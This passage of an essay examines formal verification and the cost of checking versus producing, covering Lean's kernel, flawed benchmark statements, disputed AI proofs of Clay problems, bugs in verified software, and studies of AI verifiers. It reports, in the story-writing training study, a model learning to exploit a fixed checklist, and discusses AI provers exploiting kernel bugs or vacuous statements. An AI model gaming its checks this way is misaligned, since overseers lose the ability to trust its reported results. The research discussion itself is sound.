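In other fields, the equivalent of a kernel would be a small program that could accept or reject a claim without trusting whoever made it. Many compilers include something close to this, a type checker, which rejects a program that tries to multiply a name by a date. But a type checker tests only for certain kinds of errors. It will accept an accounting program that adds the same tax twice, because both additions involve numbers. CompCert's checker for register assignments performs a more demanding test, but it also covers only one part of the translation.

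When people state in Lean what a program should do, they can use Lean's kernel to check a proof that the program does it. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe doing this for cryptographic code in actual use, as part of an Ethereum Foundation project. Software translates the Rust code into Lean, two AI systems look for proofs that it matches a mathematical specification, and the kernel checks every proof. Klaus and colleagues conclude that output from the AI systems cannot compromise soundness. They wrote this in May 2026, before the bugs of that summer, and it holds only if the kernel has no bug that an AI prover could exploit. The translator must also be trusted, because the proof is about the Lean version of the code. If the translation is wrong, the Rust program may have an error even though the proof is valid.

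Cryptography also has small checkers. A program that verifies a digital signature is short and public, and a forger can fool it only by solving a problem that everyone believes to be infeasible. That belief is part of the trusted base, whereas a bug-free kernel's verdict would stand even if an adversary had unlimited computing power. As with signed programs, a valid signature shows only who signed a statement, not whether the statement is true.

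There is no kernel for claims about the world. Suppose researchers report that a drug lowered blood pressure by an average of 8 points in 200 patients. A program can recalculate the average from the 200 recorded changes and confirm it, but it would also do so if the monitor had been faulty or someone had made up the numbers. No rule can distinguish a true measurement from a false one by its symbols, because "−8" looks the same in both cases. The researchers could add an axiom that the monitor was accurate, but a critic is likely to doubt that very assumption. A second monitor, like a second checker, would make an accidental error much less likely to go unnoticed, but someone inventing the data could invent both sets of readings.

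## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

If every checker that accepted the Riemann proof was right, Alpöge has proved the statement that Mathlib calls `RiemannHypothesis`. No kernel can check whether that statement faithfully expresses the Riemann Hypothesis. People have to compare the formal statement with the claim they meant, and in 2026 they often found that the two differed.

### Mathlib's Riemann Hypothesis

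The hypothesis is about the zeta function, written ζ, which takes a complex number s and returns another. When the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and so on for ever. For other values of s the sum does not converge, and mathematicians use the only extension of the function that has a derivative everywhere except at s = 1. This function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and every other negative even number. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. In Mathlib, the hypothesis reads:

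```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop` | Gives a sentence this name, without claiming that it is true |
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(s) is zero, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
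| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is one half. |

Small details can change what the formal statement means. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so n + 1 starts at 1 and the excluded numbers start at −2. With n + 2, they would start at −4. The zero at −2, whose real part is not one half, would then be a counterexample, and anyone could disprove the formal statement in a few lines. The 1 / 2 means one half only because the real part of s has the type of a real number in Lean. For natural numbers, Lean rounds division down, so 1 / 2 is 0.

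In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) call the history behind the exclusion of s = 1 somewhat embarrassing. At s = 1 the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so ζ has no value there. But functions that lack values at some points are inconvenient to work with in Lean, so developers let them return arbitrary "junk" values at those points. The junk value for ζ(1) followed from an earlier convention that 1/0 is 0, and nobody chose it deliberately.

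Mathlib builds ζ by first using an integral to define a function Λ₀ that has a proper value everywhere. It then defines Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s) and multiplies Λ(s) by a factor that equals 1 at s = 1 to get ζ(s). At s = 1 the last fraction in Λ is 1/0, which Lean takes to be 0, so Lean's ζ(1) is Λ₀(1) − 1.

Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude s = 1. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the junk value there happened to be 0, then 1 would count as a zero whose real part is not one half, and the statement would be trivially false. After what they describe as a lengthy and delicate computation, Loeffler and Stoll found that the value is ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is about 0.577. They proved in Lean that it isn't 0. The first wording was therefore equivalent to the hypothesis, but only by luck. With the added clause excluding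 s = 1, a reader doesn't need to know about the computation.

### The definitions underneath

The statement is only a few lines long because `riemannZeta` is defined elsewhere. That definition relies on the definitions of π, the gamma function and integrals, which in turn rely on those of limits and real numbers. An error in any of them could change what the Riemann Hypothesis means in Mathlib without changing the text of the statement. The code that builds ζ and related functions from the integral is several thousand lines long.

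A reader doesn't have to follow the whole definition to know that it defines ζ. Only one function has a derivative everywhere except at 1 and equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s exceeds 1. Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta` has both properties, so it must be ζ at every point except 1. A reader still relies on the definitions of complex numbers, derivatives and infinite sums. But thousands of other theorems use those definitions, and an error in them would probably have made some of those theorems unprovable.

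### A theorem that is true for the wrong reason

A new statement has no such history of use. Suppose a bank wants proof that its customers' balances never become negative, and someone writes this:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the proof, but the theorem doesn't guarantee what the bank wanted, although it appears to. ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which include no negative numbers, and Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The proof uses only the fact that no natural number is less than 0, so the theorem would also hold for a bank that let a customer with £20 withdraw £1 million.

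Replacing ℕ with ℤ, the integers, makes the statement false, so it has no valid proof. The author would then notice that the statement is missing the condition that the withdrawal is no larger than the balance, and that the bank's software has to enforce this condition.

### Defects in benchmarks

Developers measure AI provers with collections of formal statements, called benchmarks, and usually treat a solved problem as beyond dispute because the kernel has checked the proof. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings, for example that a statement subtracts natural numbers and the program could not prove the subtraction safe. For 398 findings, the checks gave a machine-checkable certificate, such as specific numbers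 that make the statement false.

Neither total is an error rate. Half of the 398 are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench, and several of the 13 versions are near-copies of one another. The largest benchmark, FormalMath, had 141 certified defects in 5,560 problems, or about one for every 40 problems. This counts only defects that a machine could prove, so it leaves out statements that are true and provable but express something other than what was meant.

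One problem in the benchmark CombiBench had a hypothesis that could never be true. The problem concerned the smallest period of a sequence, the shortest distance one can shift it without changing it. The hypothesis was that no number smaller than N is a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a sequence by 0 never changes it. Any conclusion follows from an impossible hypothesis, so a prover could "solve" the problem without any combinatorics.

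Such defects can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements with certified defects. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, many statements had been weaker than the textbook exercises they were based on, and scores fell when people repaired the statements.

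The auditors seem to have misjudged one exercise in linear algebra. Its Lean version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they write that the theorem needs. The proof requires only that every subspace has a complement, and this follows from the axiom of choice, which Lean includes. The Lean version is therefore more general than the exercise and still true.

Experts who write statements by hand also make mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months stating in Lean the main results of 50 recent papers from a leading journal in pure mathematics. They reviewed every statement, then had AI models audit them, which revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the Lean statement matched the published theorem, but the theorem was false as written, nearly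 always because the paper had left out a trivial assumption. For example, one theorem gives an upper bound on a positive probability, and the bound includes the logarithm of a number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0, and the theorem then implies that the probability is zero or less.

By 2 October, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 corrected statements. An accepted proof is good evidence that a statement doesn't claim too much, since a false statement would have no proof, but it is no evidence that the statement claims enough.

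### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water and air, can break down in finite time. This question is another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems, and the institute accepts several versions of it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) explains that OpenAI's result concerns fluids driven by an outside force, while most people who refer to the problem mean the version without an outside force. The institute nevertheless said that the problem had apparently been settled. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

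OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared them in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they differ. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function, F. The closest Lean theorem uses the first m + 5, which makes it weaker, because anyone who applies it has to know about one more derivative of F.

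The difference comes from how each version adds up infinitely many terms, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid. The paper's terms shrink like 1/|k|³ and the Lean proof's like 1/|k|⁴. The number of grid points at a distance of about r grows in proportion to r, so the terms at that distance add up to about 1/r² in the paper and 1/r³ in Lean. Both infinite sums are finite, but the faster decrease requires one more derivative of F. A second, deeper discrepancy concerns the pressure. The paper bounds one of its effects using one measure of the velocity, and the Lean proof uses a different argument whose bound also depends on how sharply the velocity varies.

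Bastounis and colleagues object to treating the Lean proof as evidence for the paper's argument, though they do not dispute the final theorem or claim that the paper is wrong. To show that a Lean proof can differ from the written proof it is supposed to formalise, they gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a bad proof and asked for that proof in Lean. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean's acceptance of the result did not confirm the original proof.

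According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI has responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is as secure as the Lean proof and its formal statement, and the paper needs referees like any other. This response defends the theorem well, but it is less helpful to mathematicians who are studying the paper to learn why the theorem is true and may have assumed that each lemma was verified.

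Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The claim covers every text anyone could write, including deliberately awkward ones. Specialists can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues did this themselves, and describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

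### Whether OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem is the one Clay asked for

In the Navier–Stokes case people agreed about the theorem and questioned the paper, but the dispute over OpenAI's next Clay problem, on Yang–Mills theory, is about the theorem itself. Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. A solution to the problem must prove both that a quantum version of the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved existence.

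The mathematical physicist Peter Woit complained the same week that nobody could tell what this meant. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) he noted that "existence" could refer to a theory in a finite volume or in the whole of space. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, who wrote the official description of the problem, require a theory in the whole of space, though they say that even one in a finite volume would be a major breakthrough.

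OpenAI had given the proof to a committee of five physicists, including Jaffe. They declared themselves satisfied on 10 November and published about a million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the Lean formalization matched the problem and judged that OpenAI's model had solved the first part. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page prose proof.

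Woit replied in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the claim to have solved half the problem was untrue. The objection concerns the official description of the problem, in which Jaffe and Witten exclude proofs that establish existence by compactness alone, without establishing properties of what exists. A simple compactness argument shows that any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sublist that closes in on some limit, but it tells us almost nothing about which number the limit is. Critics say that OpenAI used a similar argument to show that approximations to Yang–Mills theory have a limit, but has not shown enough about that limit.

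Three texts need to be compared: the Lean statement, OpenAI's description of its result, and the Clay problem. Woit describes the committee's assessments as mainly checking the Lean statement against OpenAI's description. If he is right, they cannot answer his objection, which is about the Clay problem. Jaffe's place on the committee is some reason to think its members had the official conditions in mind, while Witten's praise is compatible with either view. Readers could at least narrow the disagreement without reading a million lines of proof, because it depends on which properties of the limit the Lean statement includes.

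### What a proof about a program leaves out

The theorem behind a verified program may cover much less than the whole program, although people who call a program verified usually mean all of it, including the parts that read files and use the network. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that run on several computers at once and whose developers had proved them correct. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Most arose where verified code relied on a false assumption about unverified code, and a few were in the specifications.

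In 2026 Kiran Gopinathan used an AI agent to repeat the exercise on newer software. His post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how he tested lean-zip, the verified version of zlib that AI agents had written in Lean. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte returns the original. Gopinathan asked Claude to look for faults, after removing the proofs and documentation so that it wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran the software more than 105 million times on deliberately malformed input, a method called fuzzing.

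It found no memory errors in the verified code, but did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the software that supports every compiled Lean program. When a program requests an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. It stores this total in 64 bits, so totals above 2⁶⁴ − 1 start again from 0. A request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes therefore reserves only 23, and the program may then write far past the end of the reserved memory. The theorem about compression was still true of the functions as Lean defines them, which have unlimited memory and no runtime.

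The theorem also doesn't require the program to make files smaller, an omission that no fuzzer would report. By itself, it is true of a program whose compressor and decompressor both return their input unchanged. Lean-zip has further theorems about the compression format, and a reader who wants to know what "verified" means for it has to read those as well.

### Finding bad statements

Some defences only protect readers from being misled about which statement has been proved. The Lean community warns that an author can name a complicated definition `TheRiemannHypothesis` even though it doesn't state the hypothesis. An author can also redefine the natural numbers or their arithmetic, so that a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem means something else. Isolating the statement in its own file and comparing it with the proved theorem, as volunteers did for the Riemann proof, exposes such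 tricks. The reader then has to read only that file, but the comparison would also succeed if the statement in it didn't express what was meant.

Simple settings can catch careless mistakes. If an author mistypes a name, Lean may by default treat it as a new variable, which slightly changes the statement's meaning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this feature off so that Lean reports an error instead.

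People can check a definition by proving sanity lemmas, facts that must hold if the definition means what its author intended. Most sanity lemmas only rule out particular mistakes, but the two facts about `riemannZeta` are unusually good ones because only ζ satisfies both. An example that satisfies every hypothesis shows that the hypotheses are not contradictory, and trying to find one would have exposed the CombiBench problem. Testing a withdrawal of 3 from a balance of 2 would have exposed the problem in the bank example.

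An unexpectedly easy proof is another warning that a formal statement may not say what was meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that Aristotle, an AI prover, resolved one of Paul Erdős's problems because the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the discrepancy until the trivial proof appeared. Browning and colleagues made this a deliberate check by asking the AI models auditing their statements to look for simple proofs or disproofs.

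Two people can also state the same claim separately and prove that their versions are equivalent. Brandon Gomes and Alex Kontorovich wrote a second Lean version of the Riemann Hypothesis using the sum 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …, which converges whenever the real part of s is positive, so they did not need to extend ζ in the same way. Loeffler and Stoll thought it would be interesting to prove the two versions equivalent, but had not tried. Such a proof would make an accidental error in either version much less likely, but by the regress argument it could not reveal a mistake that both shared.

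AI models are now useful for checking formal statements, but they can't yet replace people. On 92 labelled problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct. Browning and colleagues used newer models, which found mistakes that a careful team of experts had missed. The team still reviewed each finding before changing anything.

### Forecasts, experiments and advice

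Outside mathematics and software, forecasting questions come closest to having formal statements. "Will it rain in London tomorrow?" is vague, since it could rain in one district and not in another. Forecasters replace it with resolution criteria, such as whether a named weather station records at least 0.2 millimetres of rain between midnight and midnight. Everyone then knows what would count as a yes, so forecasters who disagree are disagreeing about the same event.

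The criteria can still fail to capture what the question meant. Suppose that in October 2026 someone had asked whether anyone would prove the Riemann Hypothesis by the end of the year. If the criterion was that Lean's official kernel accepts a proof of Mathlib's statement, the answer is yes. If the criterion was that the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises a solution, the answer must be no, because its rules require a two-year wait. A forecaster could understand the mathematics and still get the forecast wrong by misreading the criteria.

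Resolution criteria also depend on people and instruments in a way that Lean's definitions don't. The rain gauge may break, or an agency may change how it counts the unemployed halfway through the year. Someone then has to decide what the question's author would have wanted. Authors can name a second source in advance, but they can't list everything that might go wrong.

Before a clinical trial, researchers can register which patients they will study, what they will measure and when. This fixes the claim about as precisely as resolution criteria do, but people often care about a different claim. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart-attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that more patients died on two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide,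 than on a placebo. The claim that the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats was precise, well tested and true, but doctors needed to know whether the drugs reduced deaths.

Mathematicians can prove that two formal statements are equivalent, but only another trial could show whether fewer irregular heartbeats meant fewer deaths. Medical definitions also have no fixed stopping point. A blood-pressure reading depends on the cuff, the patient's posture and how long they have rested, and each of those could be specified further.

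Good advice is hardest to state formally. If someone asks whether to accept a job in another city, an adviser could offer a precise claim, such as that they will earn more there in five years, but they might earn more and still wish they had stayed near their parents. Adding criteria for family, health and interesting work means deciding how much each should count, and the person asking may not know, or may feel differently after moving. Two people with identical offers could receive opposite answers and both be well advised. A mathematician formalizing a statement tries to write down a meaning that experts already share, whereas an adviser often has to help the person work out what they want. Until then, there is no intended claim for a formal statement to match.

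## Is checking easier than producing outside mathematics?

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by giving two factors:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

A patient reader can confirm this by hand, because the multiplication takes only 108 single-digit products and some addition. Finding the factors was much harder. Every factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 is one more than a multiple of 134, but someone who tried only those numbers in order would not reach the smaller factor until the 1,445,580th attempt. Cole had better methods, but the story goes that he still needed three years of Sundays.

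Édouard Lucas had shown in 1876 that the number isn't prime, using a test that doesn't reveal any factors. Readers could confirm his result only by repeating a long calculation. Cole's factors are a certificate, so his readers could ignore how he had found them. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) explains that internet security depends on the same difference. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, nobody else can in practice recover them from the product, but a computer can confirm the right pair in a split second.

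Some work is like this, depending on the claims it contains. People can leave such work to a stranger or an AI system and check the result with little effort.

### Certificates and the length of proofs

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short certificate. "Short" means that the certificate's length and the time needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, if the question is "Does this number have a factor between 1 and a million?", the factor is the certificate. If it is "Can this partly filled Sudoku grid be completed?", for grids of any size, the certificate is the completed grid. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are far harder to answer than their certificates are to check, but nobody has proved it.

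Formal proofs are certificates too. A kernel checks a proof object one entry at a time, so checking time grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length, although a few kinds of step can require long calculations. But a short statement may need a very long proof. The Kepler conjecture fits in a sentence, and Hales's formal proof took hundreds of thousands of lines of script.

No program can calculate, from the length of a provable statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. Suppose one could, and consider statements of the form "program X eventually stops". If X does stop, a record of its run proves the statement. We could therefore find out whether X stops by generating every proof object up to the limit and running the kernel on each. X would stop if the kernel accepted one of them as a proof that it stops, and would run forever otherwise. But Alan Turing proved in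 1936 that no single method can answer this question for every program, so no program can calculate the limit. Checking a proof takes little computation relative to its length, but some provable statements have no proof short enough for anyone to store.

### Claims that something does not exist

NP guarantees certificates only for "yes" answers. Suppose a function takes two 64-bit numbers, which gives it about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. If one of them crashes the program, that input is a certificate that anyone can check by running the program on it. Showing by testing that no input causes a crash would require trying them all, which would take about 10²² years at a billion per second.

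The claim that no better plan exists raises the same difficulty. A driver who has to visit 20 places and return to the start can choose among about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. A shorter route would prove that the current one isn't the best. But if the current route is the best, no known kind of short proof would always show it, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

Some claims of this sort have short certificates. Cole's two factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 are both prime, and primality has short certificates, so the factors and their certificates together prove that the number has no other factors apart from 1 and itself. CompCert's developers proved that their compiler was free of whole classes of error, but they had designed it with the proof in mind, an advantage that someone checking a stranger's program doesn't have.

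Showing that a flaw exists is usually much easier. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) calls tasks "witness-admitting" when wrong answers have a witness, something that proves the error and that a person can check against a small part of the answer. Subjective judgments often have no witnesses, and neither do claims that something exists when nobody has constructed it. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, relies on witnesses in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large program, but that if a model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily judge whether it is one. Debate between AI systems also relies on witnesses.

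### Wei's verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that ease of checking largely determines what AI will learn to do. His essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. During training a model makes a great many attempts and learns from the score each one gets. Wei therefore lists five conditions for a task to be verifiable:

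- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- One can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the solution's real quality.
- The check can rank solutions from worse to better.

His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and tests them. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a given size. A computer can measure any attempt immediately, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon is a slightly better answer.

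Wei acknowledges that checking can take as long as producing, or longer. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it improves people's health would take years. He adds that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests, can make checking easier. But the preparation can introduce errors. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that language models, like people, leave out some correct answers when they write lists of acceptable ones, and that these omissions carry over into the rewards used in training.

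Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to verify. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison.

Factoring is a harder case for the law. Finding the factors of a product of two 1,000-digit primes is a problem with a solution, and it meets Wei's first four conditions, but nobody expects to train a model to do it. It fails the fifth condition because a guess that is wrong in one digit is usually no more useful than a random number. Easy checking is therefore not enough unless the check also shows which attempts are getting closer. Wei could reply that factoring such numbers isn't "possible to solve" in his sense, but then we often couldn't tell what the law predicts for a problem until somebody had solved it.

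Another of Wei's examples shows why the fourth condition is hard to meet. He writes that building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years, while any layperson can quickly verify that it is working properly. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but not whether a stranger could read their private messages. Verifying that the messages are private would require showing that no way for a stranger to read them exists. If laypeople trained a model by clicking around the websites it built, the model would get little reward for making them secure.

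### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people believe checking is easier than producing because they are thinking of problems in NP, a class defined by having solutions that are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that stops. This is trivial to do, since the program can just print "hello" and end, but Turing proved that no method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops.

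The best reply in the discussion under the post is that a customer doesn't have to accept arbitrary work. If they ask for a program that stops and receive one whose behaviour depends on an unsolved problem, they can send it back and ask for a simpler one, or for a proof. Another example from the discussion is numbers with exactly two prime factors, which are easy to make and hard to recognise, but whoever made one can supply the factors. Many websites already refuse raw HTML, the code that web pages consist of, from users because it is hard to tell whether it is harmless, and offer a simpler formatting language instead.

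Another commenter points out that for a fixed yes-or-no question, checking never has to be harder than answering, because the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer independently. Checking can be harder in Wentworth's example because the two tasks differ. The producer may choose any program that stops, while the checker has to handle every program.

These replies assume that the producer wants the work to be easy to check. A dishonest producer needs to hide only one flaw, while the checker has to look everywhere. One participant argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing it only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Someone replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under the same penalty either.

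Commenters who think checking is easy propose having a second AI system look for hidden flaws, since a correct report of a flaw is easy to confirm. One of them looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. This supports Leike's claim about bugs. But another commenter asks how anyone would know when to stop, since fixing every problem the second system reports does not show that none are left. No one in the thread gives a good answer.

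Wentworth later wrote in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that this question may explain most of his disagreement about AI with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate. If checking solutions is generally easy, people can safely delegate almost anything. There is less room to disagree that a reported flaw is usually easy to confirm, and that showing there are no flaws takes a lot of effort unless the producer has made the work easy to check.

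### What language models can check

These arguments are about what a perfect checker could do. A particular model or person may be unable to use the advantage that checking has over producing in principle, so researchers have measured that advantage in practice. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes factual, computational and aesthetic kinds. People can pick a name from a list when they can't recall it, confirm a solution they could never have found, and recognise great prose without being able to write any.

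In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined a generation–verification gap that applies to all three. A model answers each question many times and then judges its own answers. The gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers, so it is positive when the model's judgment favors correct answers. The models they tested are now old, but the pattern is still informative.

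On 3,610 trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every model. The largest model, Qwen-2 72B, answered 41% correctly, but when it didn't know an answer, it couldn't recognise the correct one. Song and colleagues then tried 288 Sudoku puzzles on 4 × 4 grids, which can be checked just by looking for repeated digits in four rows, four columns and four boxes.

| Model | Accuracy of all answers | Gap, in percentage points |
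|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 0.66% | −0.09 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 0.62% | 0.04 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.09% | −0.07 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.82% | 16.99 |

The largest model roughly tripled its accuracy by discarding answers it judged wrong, while the smaller ones gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that even this simple check takes some reasoning, and that the models had probably seen little Sudoku checking in training. When they paired different models on mathematics problems, the gap grew with the size of the checker. It shrank with the size of the producer, because better models make errors that are harder to spot. A checker that is good enough for today's models may therefore be inadequate for stronger ones.

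Some later papers use the same term differently. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the gap as the share of questions for which at least one of a model's attempts is correct, minus the share for which the checker picks a correct attempt. A large gap in this sense is a sign of poor checking, whereas in Song and colleagues' sense it is a sign of useful checking.

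Checking can be only slightly easier than producing, even on questions with definite answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that on the benchmarks MMLU-Pro and MATH, models without an answer key were only slightly better at checking an answer than at producing one. This makes sense when the answer is a single number, because often the only way to check it is to work it out again. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* cites a study in which models were better at writing test oracles, which state what a program should output, than at telling which oracles were correct.

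On other tasks, a model can become good at checking answers without becoming good at producing them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) considers Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a graph that visit every point once. They are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The paper proves that a model can learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones while its chance of producing a correct answer rises by no more than a constant factor, which may still leave that chance negligible.

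Mathematical proofs written in words are a more demanding test. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems that human experts had already graded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Coin flips would score 50%. The models' scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the smaller open models came within about ten points of the best commercial ones.

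The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated a faulty step as though it were valid, or supplied a missing argument themselves and then approved the proof. Naik and colleagues took advantage of the second tendency with a prompt that asks the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed repairs. They combined specialised prompts like this one with general ones to get twelve judgments on each proof, and required eight approvals to accept it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs that got the same verdict in all three runs also rose, from 76.8% to 92.0%.

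Naik and colleagues conclude that checking such proofs doesn't require the strongest models. Their evidence supports this if other models only need to match the strongest ones, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong about one time in eight. They measured only checking, so the study doesn't show how much harder the proofs were to write.

For work with no correct answer, the best recent evidence comes from story writing. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had small models write several stories from one prompt, compare every pair and choose the best. GPT-5.2, an outside judge, preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time, even when the model had only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

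They then used this judgment in training. A frozen copy of the 4-billion-parameter model compared stories written by the version being trained. It used one criterion at first, and another was added every 100 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from before and after training, and preferred the later story 70.5% of the time. Changing the criteria mattered because the model learned to exploit a fixed checklist. Its scores on the checklist kept rising, but the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps. Training with changing criteria also raised the model's score on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed checklist.

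So checking can be easier than producing even when the answers aren't formal. But choosing the better of two stories is easier than deciding whether either is good, and comparing them wouldn't expose a false claim that both contained. HealthBench has a related limitation, since its criteria cover things like whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but not whether the patient recovers.

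### Four tasks in order of checking cost

A Sudoku solution takes less work to check, relative to producing it, than a program, a security audit or a research plan. An ordinary grid has 27 rows, columns and boxes in total, and the checker only has to confirm that each contains the digits 1 to 9, while the solver may have to try and abandon many possibilities. The difference widens on larger grids, because checking time grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells, but every known general solving method can take exponentially longer.

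Programs come next, though their place in the order depends on what the programmer supplies. If a program comes with a formal specification and a proof, the customer only has to read the specification and run a proof-checking kernel. The producer does nearly all the work, as the developers of seL4 did. Without a proof, the customer can read the code or run tests, which take little effort but cover few inputs. Wei notes that following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one's own.

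A flaw found in a security audit can be easier to confirm than to find. Claude needed many hours of fuzzing to find the crash in lean-zip, but anyone could confirm it with one small file. The customer also wants to know that the auditor missed nothing, and checking that takes at least as much work as a second audit, which may miss the same flaw.

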